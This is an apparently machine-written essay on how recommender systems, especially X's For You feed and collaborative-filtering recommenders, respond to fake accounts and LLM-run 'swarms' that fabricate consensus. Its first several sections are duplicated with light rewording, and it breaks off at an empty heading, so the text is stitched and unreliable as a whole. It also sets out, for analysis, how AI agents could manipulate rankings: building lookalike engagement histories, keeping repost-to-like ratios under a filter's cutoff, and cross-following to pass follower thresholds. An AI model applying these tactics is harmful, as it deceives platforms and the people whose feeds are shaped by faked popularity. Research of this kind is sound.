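# How Recommender Systems Respond to AI-Generated Fake Communities

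## Rankings, fake accounts and language-model agents

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order, as in a social media feed. *Better Feeds* (2025), the Knight-Georgetown Institute's guide for platforms and policymakers, also applies the term to search engines, streaming services, online shops and games. These services hold far more material than anyone could look through, so their software relies heavily on what other users have done. For example, a video that many people watched to the end is probably worth offering to someone else.

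That inference is sound as long as the reactions come from separate people who decided independently. But the software can only track accounts, and one operator can hold thousands of them. People ran fake accounts long before generative AI. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, let the same operator also supply the conversation, including the posts, the disagreements in the replies, and the doubters who are eventually persuaded.

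### Three steps to a ranking

Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, part of a course for developers, describes a typical system that works in three steps. The system first uses quick methods to gather candidates, which on YouTube means cutting billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more exact model then scores each candidate for the user. Finally, the system adjusts the list by removing items the user has explicitly disliked, raising fresher ones and keeping some variety, and shows the top few, perhaps ten.

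Scoring usually turns on engagement, the industry's word for anything users do to an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (the institute is at Columbia University, and is separate from the Knight-Georgetown one), almost every social media platform ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

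score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share)

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will react in that way, and each w is a weight that the company sets. Facebook combines likes, other reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube has predicted watch time since 2012, because ranking by clicks had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. X has published code for its feed, so outsiders can examine at least one such system in detail.

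A fake like affects this sum indirectly, through the record of past behaviour that the model uses to make its predictions or, in some systems, through a raw count of reactions. Fake activity can also affect the earlier step of selecting candidates, by making a post look active enough to be included.

Feeds, trending lists and search engines use reactions differently. In a feed, the user enters no query, so the platform has almost complete control over what appears, and it usually shows each person something different. A trending list is public and shows topics whose activity has risen sharply above their usual level, so timing matters more than volume. A subject that thousands of people discuss every day may never appear, while an obscure phrase that jumps from ten posts an hour to a thousand may. In a search engine, the query narrows the field before ranking begins. Web search engines have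 also long treated a link from one page to another as a kind of endorsement, so manipulators create fake pages and fake links.

### The feedback loop

Recommender systems use reactions to a post to decide who sees it next, and those viewers supply the next reactions. In an invented example, a platform shows every new post to 100 people, and then to 20 more for each reaction it gets. If 4 percent of viewers react, the first 100 people give 4 reactions, which bring 80 new viewers, whose reactions bring 64 more, and so on until the post stops spreading at about 500 viewers in all. If an operator adds 30 fake likes in the first round, the second round has 680 viewers instead of 80. Later rounds shrink at the same rate as before, and the total comes to about 3,500, so the fake likes have added about 3,000 views from real people.

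The post still fades, because real viewers like it no better than before. The operator gains more the closer the post already was to spreading by itself. If 4 percent of real viewers like the post, each fake like is worth 100 views. At 4.9 percent it is worth about 1,000, and above 5 percent each round of views is larger than the last, so the post spreads without fake likes. A simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's primer has the same kind of threshold for reducing a post's visibility. Making a post 10 percent less visible hardly changed its reach, but making it 20 percent less visible cut its reach tenfold.

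The platform in my example is naive. A system that compared reactions with showings would lower the post's score, because the second audience of 680 gave only about 27 reactions, while the first 100 showings had seemed to produce 34. How well a ranking resists fake engagement depends a good deal on whether it makes this correction, and how soon.

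## Rankings, fake accounts and language-model agents

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order. Social media feeds are the familiar example, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers, also includes search engines, streaming services, online shops and games. These services hold far more material than anyone could look through, so their software relies heavily on what other users have done. For example, a video that many people watched to the end is probably worth showing to someone else.

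That inference is sound if the reactions come from separate people who each made up their own mind. But the software has data only on accounts, and one operator can control thousands of them. People ran fake accounts long before generative AI. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, also let an operator generate the conversation, including the posts, the disagreements in the replies, and the doubters who are eventually persuaded.

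### Three steps to a ranking

Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, part of a course for developers, describes a typical system in three steps. The system first gathers candidates using quick methods, which on YouTube cut billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then scores each candidate for the user. Finally, the system removes items the user has explicitly disliked, raises fresher ones, keeps some variety, and shows the top few, perhaps ten.

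Scoring usually turns on engagement, the industry's word for anything users do to an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (the institute is at Columbia University, and is separate from the Knight-Georgetown one), almost every social media platform ranks posts mainly by how likely the user is to engage with them. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

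score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share)

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will react that way, and each w is a weight the company sets. Facebook combines likes, other reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube predicts watch time. Before 2012 it ranked by clicks, which led to many clickbait thumbnails. X has published code for its feed, so outsiders can examine at least one such system in detail.

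A fake like affects this sum indirectly, through the past behaviour the model uses to make its predictions or, in systems that use one, through a raw count of reactions. Fake activity can also matter earlier, by making a post look active enough to become a candidate for ranking.

Feeds, trending lists and search engines use reactions differently. A feed has no query, so the platform has almost complete control over what each user sees next, and the results usually differ from person to person. A trending list is public and shows topics whose activity has risen sharply above their usual level, so timing matters more than volume. A subject that thousands of people discuss every day may never appear, while an obscure phrase that jumps from ten posts an hour to a thousand may. In a search engine, the query limits the possible results before any ranking begins. Web search engines have also long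 treated a link from one page to another as a kind of endorsement, so manipulators create fake pages and links.

### The feedback loop

Reactions to a post determine who sees it next, and those viewers supply the next reactions, so fake likes added early can have a large effect. In an invented example, a platform shows every new post to 100 people, and then to 20 more for each reaction it gets. If 4 percent of viewers react, the first 100 people give 4 reactions, which bring 80 new viewers, whose reactions bring 64 more, and so on until the post has reached about 500 people in all. If an operator adds 30 fake likes in the first round, the second round has 680 viewers instead of 80. Later rounds shrink at the same rate as before, and the total comes to about 3,500, so the 30 fake likes have added about 3,000 views from real people.

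The post still fades because fake likes don't make real viewers more likely to like it. The operator gains more if the post was already close to spreading by itself. If 4 percent of real viewers like the post, each fake like adds 100 views. At 4.9 percent, each adds about 1,000. Above 5 percent, every round of views is larger than the last, and the post spreads without fake likes. A simulation from the Knight First Amendment Institute has the same kind of threshold. Making a post 10 percent less visible hardly changed its reach, but making it 20 percent less visible cut its reach tenfold.

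The platform in the example is naive. A system that compared reactions with showings would lower the post's score, because the second audience of 680 gave only about 27 reactions, while the first 100 showings had seemed to produce 34. Much of a ranking system's resistance to fakery depends on whether it makes that correction, and how soon.

### Who stands behind the accounts

A *fleet* is a set of many accounts under one operator's control. Computer scientists use the term *Sybil attack* for gaining influence in a system by creating many false identities, such as voting a hundred times in an online poll from a hundred email addresses. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* means accounts acting together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. The phrase is best known from Facebook's owner, Meta, whose *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes its policy of removing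 such networks for the deception itself, "no matter what they post". A shorter definition on Meta's transparency site adds a purpose, the manipulation of public debate for a strategic goal. A shop that secretly buys 500 likes for its own shoes fits the broader definition but probably not this one.

A *synthetic community* is a group whose posters, commenters and voters are all, or nearly all, accounts in a fleet. It may be a whole forum, or only the replies under one post. *Amplification* is the reach that a ranking system gives content among people outside the fleet. A synthetic community can be very busy and get no amplification.

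AI-written content, AI-run accounts and accounts that hide a common operator can each occur without the others, though discussions of this subject often conflate them. A student who has a chatbot polish a post is putting AI-written content on a human account. An openly labelled weather bot posts automatically without deceiving anyone, and Moltbook is a social network meant for AI agents. Around the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used human staff and no language models to run fake Twitter accounts that hid their common operator.

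Fake accounts damage a ranking because one person secretly controls many of them. Five hundred likes are evidence because they represent 500 people's judgments. If one person controls all the accounts, the likes represent only one judgment, regardless of who or what wrote the accompanying text. AI matters because it makes the 500 accounts cheaper to run and harder to recognise as one person's.

The three now tend to appear together. Every network listed as removed in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI in some form, though some used it for little more than a profile photo. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly reports that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and ordinary social media accounts.

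### From botnets to swarms

*IO Factory* (2026), a study that simulates influence campaigns, describes the bots of earlier campaigns as "repetitive, brittle, and poor at conversation". They posted the same slogans on fixed schedules. This repetition pushed topics up the rankings, but it also exposed the bots, because investigators could look for accounts too similar to be independent.

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide what to post and do, and then acts on those decisions. A group of agents can phrase the same point in many ways, keep each persona's biography and opinions consistent for months, argue with strangers and with one another, and drop whatever gets no response. Meta describes a commercial network based in Israel that did some of this. Its main accounts posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists, and automated accounts replied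 to them with AI-written comments that fitted each post. The operators called the arrangement "Mother-Child" and used it to make the main accounts look popular enough for the ranking system to spread them further.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, coordinate toward shared goals while varying their tone, adapt to people's responses as they arrive, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. Its main concern is that such a swarm could fabricate consensus. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people revise their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to think than in response to evidence. A crowd's judgment is informative only when its members judge independently. An operator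 can make a view seem to have been reached independently by placing it in many unconnected communities, in each one's own idiom, and having the accounts like one another's posts. Readers who believe this then pass the view on themselves, so it also spreads among real people.

Language models have changed people's firmly held beliefs in laboratory experiments, and fabricated videos and news outlets appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Participants in those experiments had agreed to read the arguments, but an operator on a social platform must first get people to see them.

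Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian operation of 2016 as an example of a campaign that did badly. Only 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its Twitter content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The article attributes this partly to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could remove. That may be right, but the figures would also fit a less alarming explanation, that few people outside this narrow audience were interested in the material, which cheaper labour would not change.

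The article presents the rest as forecast. One adversary could command thousands of personas, millions of small experiments could test which wording works, and agents could settle into a community and slowly shift its norms. The article treats the harms as conditional on how platforms rank, moderate and make money.

Part of the forecast has since come true. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of a September 2026 New York Times article, describes influence campaigns by Iran, China and Israeli firms in which AI agents built on freely downloadable Chinese models handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. The article calls the campaigns crude. Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans. The Jerusalem Post (2026), covering the same investigation, reports that the co-founder of IntelEye, one of the Israeli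 firms, said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 of them worked, and that its agents had little success in boosting engagement by commenting. The co-founder, who described the exercise as defensive research and denied that the company runs influence campaigns, had some reason to play down the results.

A month later Schroeder and a different group of co-authors still found "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, sort AI-enabled campaigns into four levels:

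- AI helps human operators write, translate or vary messages.
- Many distinct personas push a common line, with people still directing them.
- Agents respond to engagement, change their messages or targets, and coordinate with less supervision.
- Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The authors call this level speculative.

The campaigns in the Times report seem to fall between the second and third levels. They had the autonomy of the third, but the published accounts give little information about whether the agents learned from the responses they got. According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), it is still an open question whether any of this changes public opinion.

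### The defences on offer

The measures proposed in the *Science* paper would make swarms expensive to run and likely to be caught, but are not expected to keep them out altogether. Platforms would continuously run detectors for statistically improbable coordination, under public audit, and test them against simulated swarms. Users could choose to label or hide posts that score as probable swarm output. Stronger proof of where accounts and content come from, such as cryptographic credentials, would make mass fakery more expensive, and an international network of researchers would pool evidence. The proposal most closely tied to ranking is that platforms discount synthetic engagement when they order posts and share revenue with creators.

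Each proposal has a weakness that its authors concede. Attackers can train their agents to imitate the statistics of a genuine grassroots campaign. Identity checks exclude people without documents and endanger dissidents, and operators can hijack verified accounts. Platforms also have a reason to hesitate, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They could also overcorrect. If they respond to a flood of machine-written posts by giving more weight to follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, both bots and ordinary people lose their audience.

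The evidence on detection so far is more encouraging than the forecast. Meta says it found the networks described in its August 2026 report through behaviour, technical traces and network analysis, and that these methods still work against operators who use AI. Meta bases that judgment on the networks it caught, and nobody knows how many it missed.

### Reach outside the fleet

We judge each ranking method and defence below by whether fake activity helps content reach people outside the fleet of fake accounts, and by how many resources that takes.

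Activity within the fleet is not evidence that the ranking spread its content, because the operator controls those accounts. Follower counts are also weak evidence. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one Instagram account in the "Mother-Child" network, but that figure does not separate interested people from other fake accounts or measure how many followers came through the ranking. The proper test is to compare the content's reach with what it would have been without the fake activity. *IO Factory* makes a similar comparison, running each simulated campaign against a matched run with no operators, but the people it influences are also simulated, and it measures changes in their opinions rather than the content's reach. Platforms could run the experiment on real feeds, but outsiders mostly cannot.

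Generating text now costs an operator little, but the operator also pays for accounts, for the time needed to make them look established, and for replacing the ones that platforms remove. By IntelEye's own figures, nine of every ten accounts it bought were useless, so each working account cost ten times the list price. A defence can therefore succeed without identifying any fakes if it makes each genuine view cost the operator more than it is worth to them.

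## How a feed that predicts engagement responds to fake audiences

X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its For You feed in stages during 2026, while YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook keep theirs private. The January release covered the architecture but left out the weights, the training data and the trained model (PPC Land, 2026). In May X added a program that runs the whole process and a small trained model to use with it. In August it added the weights, more of the filters and the training code.

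X still withholds the parts needed to determine how much a fleet of fake accounts can achieve. *What's missing* lists the gaps in the August release, including the live parameters of the ranking model, several cutoffs, and the method for building each user's history of actions. The public model has only two layers, while production "uses a larger model with more layers and wider embeddings", according to a statement from X quoted in *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* (onyxdigital, 2026). Readers of the code can therefore find where a fake reaction enters, but they cannot calculate how far it moves a real score.

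### How X builds a feed

When someone opens the feed, the system collects a few thousand candidate posts. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find posts from other accounts, the system uses two-tower retrieval (X, 2026). One neural network turns the user's characteristics and past engagement into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turns each post into a vector of the same length. The system multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. With two-number vectors, a user at (0.9, 0.1) would get a total of 0.82 with a post at (0.9, 0.1) and 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9). The August code also draws on SimClusters, an older Twitter system that groups accounts into communities by whom they follow.

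Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A model called Phoenix, which X adapted from its sister company xAI's Grok model, scores the rest. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It uses identifiers for posts, authors and users, along with the record of who engaged with what, but not the content of the posts. This is a form of *collaborative filtering*, which means recommending items to a person because people with similar histories chose them. A separate service built on Grok checks the content of posts for spam and rule-breaking. Fluent AI-written text therefore doesn't raise a post's predicted engagement directly, though it may attract real reactions and help the post get past the spam checks.

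For each post, Phoenix estimates the probability that the viewer will take each of many actions. X listed 15 actions in January. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a step-by-step reading of the August code, counts about sixty. The system combines the probabilities in a weighted sum like the one shown earlier, with negative weights for actions such as blocks and reports.

*X published the real rules of reach* (2026) reproduces the August weights from the public code, and a Russian news article, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), gives the same figures for the main actions. The table compares them with the weights from Twitter's first release of ranking code in 2023, which PostEverywhere attributes to the original documentation. A dash means the source lists no separate weight.

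| Action | April 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the link to share it | – | 20 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Share by direct message | – | 5 |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (negative feedback) | −43.2 |
| Block the author | – | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | – | −58.8 |
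| Report | −369 | −234 |

Accounts of the 2023 weights differ. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, gives a reply the weight of 27 reposts instead of 13.5. Twitter edited the file once after releasing it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, and that probably explains the difference. The August figures are already out of date too. Mick, who reads each new release for *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, had by early December found a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two changes meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

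The weights in the August code multiply probabilities, not counts. Many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score.

After the sum, the system lifts one post by a little-known author to around the 15th or 16th place and reduces the scores of repeated posts by any one author. It multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, and does the same to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. It then spreads out similar posts, selects 50, and applies a last round of safety rules, which are stricter for strangers' posts. The viewer gets about 35 posts.

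### Where fake reactions enter

X's score has no like count in it, so fake likes have to work mainly by changing what the model predicts for particular people.

Fake accounts can influence the feed mainly through its training data. Phoenix learns from how users responded to earlier posts, and X says it trained the small public model on the same "real-time engagement data" as the production system. If many accounts with a history of liking gardening posts like a new post, the model raises its estimate that other gardeners will engage with it. Antipov reports that X wrote in a code comment that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. A random collection of fake accounts is therefore much less useful, but a modest number may be enough to reach a narrow audience if they behave like that audience. Earlier bots could hardly do this, but an AI agent that chooses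 what to like in character builds up a matching history as it goes. Researchers have long tested the same weakness in other recommender systems by inserting fake profiles.

Training also sets the vectors used in retrieval. Two-tower models usually learn by moving a user's vector closer to those of the posts that user engaged with. Likes from fake accounts that resemble real users can therefore bring an author's posts into real people's candidate pools that they would not otherwise have reached. For an unknown author, this may matter more than a higher score, because the system scores only posts in the pool.

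Raw counts of reactions seem to play a smaller part. The May update fetches engagement counts for each candidate, but X does not explain in its overview how the system uses them. The August code uses the number of times a post has been shown to decide whether it qualifies for the lift given to little-known authors. The code also includes an option, off by default, to choose which post to lift based on estimated like rates. Turning it on would give fake likes a much more direct effect, because a new post has few real showings to dilute them. Mick found another count-based rule that X has built but not turned on. It would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70 percent if they got more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. An operator could keep its own posts under that ratio by adding likes.

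Follow links matter mostly when a real person follows a fake account. The account's posts then arrive through Thunder. Its original posts avoid the 0.75 reduction, and all its posts skip 26 of the visibility checks that apply to accounts the person doesn't follow. If the two accounts follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. Fake followers bring none of these benefits, but they may help an account pass a threshold. X's filter for coordinated reply spam, which onyxdigital describes, has a threshold of 1,000 followers, apparently to concentrate on small accounts. It also exempts accounts with a high "page rank", probably a measure of standing in the network. Accounts in a fleet could follow one another to get past 1,000 followers, unless X discounts such follows somewhere else.

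### One score before and after

The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are from August 2026. The viewer mostly reads about cycling, and a stranger's post promotes a bicycle brand. Between the two calculations, the model trains on reactions from fake accounts whose cycling histories closely resemble this viewer's.

| Action | Weight | Probability before | Adds | Probability after | Adds |
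|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.0100 | 5% | 0.0250 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.0100 | 0.6% | 0.0300 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.3% | 0.0030 | 0.6% | 0.0060 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.0100 | 0.1% | 0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.0216 | 0.05% | −0.0216 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.0023 | 0.001% | −0.0023 |
| **Sum** | | | **0.0091** | | **0.0571** |
| **After the 0.75 reduction** | | | **0.0068** | | **0.0428** |

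The predicted probabilities of the positive actions have doubled or tripled, but the score is more than six times higher. Before the fake reactions, the negative terms cancelled most of the positive ones, so a moderate rise in the positive terms increased the score by a much larger factor. If this viewer's feed shows posts scoring above 0.03, it now includes this one, even though the viewer's real interest in it has not changed.

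Suppose, very roughly, that the model's estimate for a like is just the like rate among similar accounts. If the post has had 2,000 real showings and 40 likes, the rate is 2 percent. If 63 fake accounts also see the post and all like it, the rate rises to about 5 percent (103 likes in 2,063 showings). The real model combines far more evidence, and the operator would also need replies, reposts and copied links, so the number of fake accounts needed could be very different.

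The higher estimate doesn't last by itself. If the feed then shows the post to another 10,000 real cyclists, who like it at their usual rate of 2 percent, the post has 303 likes in 12,063 showings, and the estimate falls back to about 2.5 percent. A model trained on showings as well as reactions makes this correction automatically, unlike a naive feed, but only after thousands of real people have seen the post. To hold the estimate at 5 percent, the operator has to keep adding about 32 fake likes for every 1,000 real showings, so the number of fake likes needed grows with the post's reach.

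Some fake likes also might not count. X says that a negative reaction affects ranking only if the post appeared in that user's home feed, a rule meant to stop groups from coordinating in a chat to report a post. If the same rule applies to likes, the fake accounts would first need the post to appear in their own home feeds, which they could probably arrange by following its author. X has not published how it builds the action history, so outsiders can't check whether the rule covers likes.

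### Safeguards that work one author at a time

The reduction for repeated authors stops one prolific account from filling a feed. The multipliers that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives (100, 62.5, 43.75 and about 34 percent) fit a simple formula. An author's first post has k = 0, the second k = 1, and so on:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

If one account wrote ten posts that would each score 1, their adjusted scores would add up to about 4.0. If ten accounts wrote one each, the total would stay at 10. The rule therefore lowers the scores of a newspaper that posts all day, but not those of a fleet of accounts that each post once.

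Blocking and muting have the same weakness. A viewer who mutes one account in a fleet must still mute the others, and although the model can learn that people dislike an author, a replacement account starts without that history. Fleets also have many accounts that qualify for the lift given to little-known authors. In August the lift applied to authors with fewer than 1,000 followers, and by December to those with fewer than 50,000. The limit of one lifted post per feed restricts fleets, because they must compete for that place with every other little-known author.

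The 0.75 reduction for strangers covers many authors at once, but it falls equally on a fleet and on a person posting for the first time. Some other rules are better suited to the problem:

- The step that spreads out similar posts compares the posts themselves, whoever wrote them. Its value against AI-written variants depends on how well it recognises the same message in different words.
- If several posts from one conversation survive the ranking, the system keeps only the highest-scoring one. A staged argument among twenty fake accounts can therefore take one place in a feed, not twenty.
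- X has built a rule against showing copies of the same image from several accounts in one feed, but had not switched it on by early December.
- X's spam checks include a scorer for coordinated replies, and 30-day labels for fast reply spam, gibberish and "llm slop".

In November X also added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X describes the label for replies this way: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." This would remove part of the gain from a staged discussion, no matter who took part in it. Mick thinks the rule is probably live but could not confirm it, because one of the switches is not in the public code. These labels depend on a language model's judgment of the post, so they introduce different errors.

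### An audit with 1,120 AI-run accounts

Lookalike accounts can work only if the feed treats a program's behaviour as a person's taste. The best evidence on this comes from an audit of X's feed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to control 1,120 accounts on X from November 5 to 28, 2024, just after the US presidential election. Each account had one of 14 personas, built from US census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of political types, with 80 accounts per persona.

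The accounts began by choosing whom to follow from X's suggestions. They then browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, half the time in the For You feed and half in the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. For every post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. Its instructions encouraged it to choose something other than ignoring for at least one in every five posts. The accounts wrote no posts and received more than 200,000 in total.

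The researchers compared the share of each type of content in the two feeds. In the table, +39.2% for toxic posts means they made up 3.9 percent of the Following feed and about 5.4 percent of For You. An asterisk marks differences that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
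|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| From authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

The feed clearly adapted to the accounts in some respects. Left-leaning personas got many more toxic posts in For You than in Following, while right-leaning personas got about the same amount in both feeds. The two groups also differed on left-leaning posts and on posts from widely followed authors. The accounts' choices probably explain more of this than their profiles do. When the researchers changed only an account's apparent age, gender or location, the average effects were mostly indistinguishable from zero. Some personas did show effects (26 of 252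 tests were significant at the 5 percent level, where chance alone would give about 13), but these pointed in different directions.

Right-leaning posts don't fit this pattern. For You raised them by about the same amount for both groups, which looks like a general tilt rather than a response to each account's taste. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, offers an explanation that requires no deliberate slant in the code. Populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share of reactions, and a model trained on reactions learns to predict that such posts will interest people. If this is right, real users have already shifted the feed for everyone by reacting a great deal, which is what a fleet of fake accounts would try to do.

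It is harder to say whether the feed adapted to these accounts as it would to people, because the study had no matched group of human users. Morosini and colleagues argue that they didn't need one, because their method requires only behaviour realistic enough to set off personalization. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (Stanford HAI, 2026) summarises a Stanford-led study which found that the algorithm wrongly treats outrage as interest, and *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports the partisan difference in its headline. The results for the AI-run accounts with left-leaning personas were similar, but only roughly, because toxic posts and ragebait are not the same thing.

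The accounts were also new, the period was unusually political, and the experiment ran more than a year before X published its current code. Most importantly for fake audiences, Morosini and colleagues measured what the feed showed their accounts, not whether those accounts' likes changed what anyone else saw. Testing that from outside would mean manipulating real people's feeds. X could run the test without showing anyone a fake post by training one copy of the model with the reactions of known fleets of fake accounts and another without them, then comparing their scores for the same real viewers.

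## Fake profiles in systems that learn from similar users

Only X could run that test on its own feed, but researchers have run versions of it on smaller systems for more than twenty years. They train a recommender on public ratings, with and without fake users, and compare the recommendations. Most of this work uses films, books and music instead of posts, but these systems have the same weakness as X's feed because they also use collaborative filtering. Researchers call inserting fake user profiles to promote or demote an item *shilling*.

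### One fake neighbour

The oldest form of collaborative filtering compares users directly. The lecture slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* illustrate it with the ratings below. Alice has rated four items on a scale of 1 to 5, and the system has to predict her rating of a fifth, the target. The last column is the Pearson correlation between each user's ratings and Alice's, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall together and −1 if they move in opposite directions.

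| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Target | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| User 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −0.54 |
| User 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.68 |
| User 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.72 |
| User 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Fake profile | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.87 |

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, give the usual formula for the prediction:

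prediction = Alice's average + Σ [similarity × (neighbour's rating of the target − neighbour's average)] ÷ Σ |similarity|

The neighbours are the users most similar to Alice. Subtracting each neighbour's average corrects for people who rate everything generously. If the system uses only one neighbour, the similarities cancel out. Without the fake profile, that neighbour is User 2, who rated the target 2, one point below that user's average of 3. The system therefore predicts 2.25 for Alice, one point below her own average of 3.25. With the fake profile, the nearest neighbour is the fake, which rated the target 5, one point above its average of 4, so the prediction rises to 4.25.

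Real systems use more neighbours, so one fake has less influence. If the system in the example used everyone with a positive similarity to Alice, a single fake profile would raise her prediction to about 3.4, and five copies would raise it to about 4.0. The fakes' influence depends on how many real users resemble Alice as closely as they do, not on how many users the site has.

The operator of a fake profile usually can't see Alice's ratings, but popular tastes are easy to guess, and a profile that copies them will resemble many users at once.

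Newer systems no longer compare users in pairs. Matrix factorisation learns a vector for every user and every item, and fake profiles shift the target item's vector much as fake likes do in X's retrieval step. Graph-based recommenders pass information along a network that links users to the items they chose, so a fake user who chose both a famous film and the target creates a path to the target from everyone who chose that film.

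### The classic attacks

Researchers call the items that a fake profile rates only for cover *filler items*. The classic attacks all give the target the highest rating (or the lowest, to bury it), and differ mainly in how they treat the filler:

- A **random attack** scatters the filler ratings around the average of all ratings in the system.
- An **average attack** scatters them around each item's own average, which many sites publish.
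- A **bandwagon attack** gives top ratings to the most popular items, which many real users have also rated, and treats the rest like a random attack.

Lam and Riedl tested random and average attacks on about a million ratings from 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to promote 22 chosen films. Each fake user rated all 3,404 films, because the algorithm gives little weight to similarity between users who have rated few of the same films. Before the attack, the average user's top forty recommendations included 0.57 of the 22 films. With 100 average-attack profiles, equal to 1.3 percent of the real users, they included about 11.5. Even 25 random-attack profiles raised the figure to about 4.6.

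The attack had much less effect on a second algorithm, which compares items instead of users and recommends films whose ratings resemble those of films the person liked. With this algorithm, the strongest promotion raised the figure from 0.24 to about 0.8. For both algorithms, the average prediction error grew by at most 0.023 points on the five-point scale, so an operator who watched only that number would probably have missed the attack.

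Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2007), in *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*, designed new attacks and found that both methods, including the item-based one that had seemed safe, were highly vulnerable to some of them. They found that hybrid systems, which combine several recommendation methods, could be more robust, and they trained a classifier to recognise attack profiles. Lam and Riedl had not disguised their fake profiles, which were easy to detect because they rated every film on the site. Much of the later research has pitted better disguises against better classifiers.

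### Rank in the model and reach among people

Fake profiles can greatly change an item's predicted rating without any real person seeing the item. In MovieLens logs, Lam and Riedl found that half of all recommendation searches ended within the first 40 films. They argued that raising a predicted rating from 2 to 3 therefore matters much less than raising it from 4 to 5, although averaging the changes would count the two equally.

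In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) used bandwagon profiles to promote an obscure film in LightGCN, a widely studied graph-based recommender. When the fakes made up 5 percent, the film climbed 1,253 places, but its success rate at entering top-twenty lists was still zero. At 10 percent, it climbed 1,375 places and the success rate was 5 percent. At 20 percent, it climbed 1,418 places and the success rate was 97 percent. The last 43 places accounted for almost all of the film's reach.

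A study that reports only the improvement in an item's rank can greatly overstate an attack's effect. Even counting how often the item appears in users' top twenty captures only one moment, while a live system keeps learning from how people respond to the items it shows them.

### A simulated audience of 200

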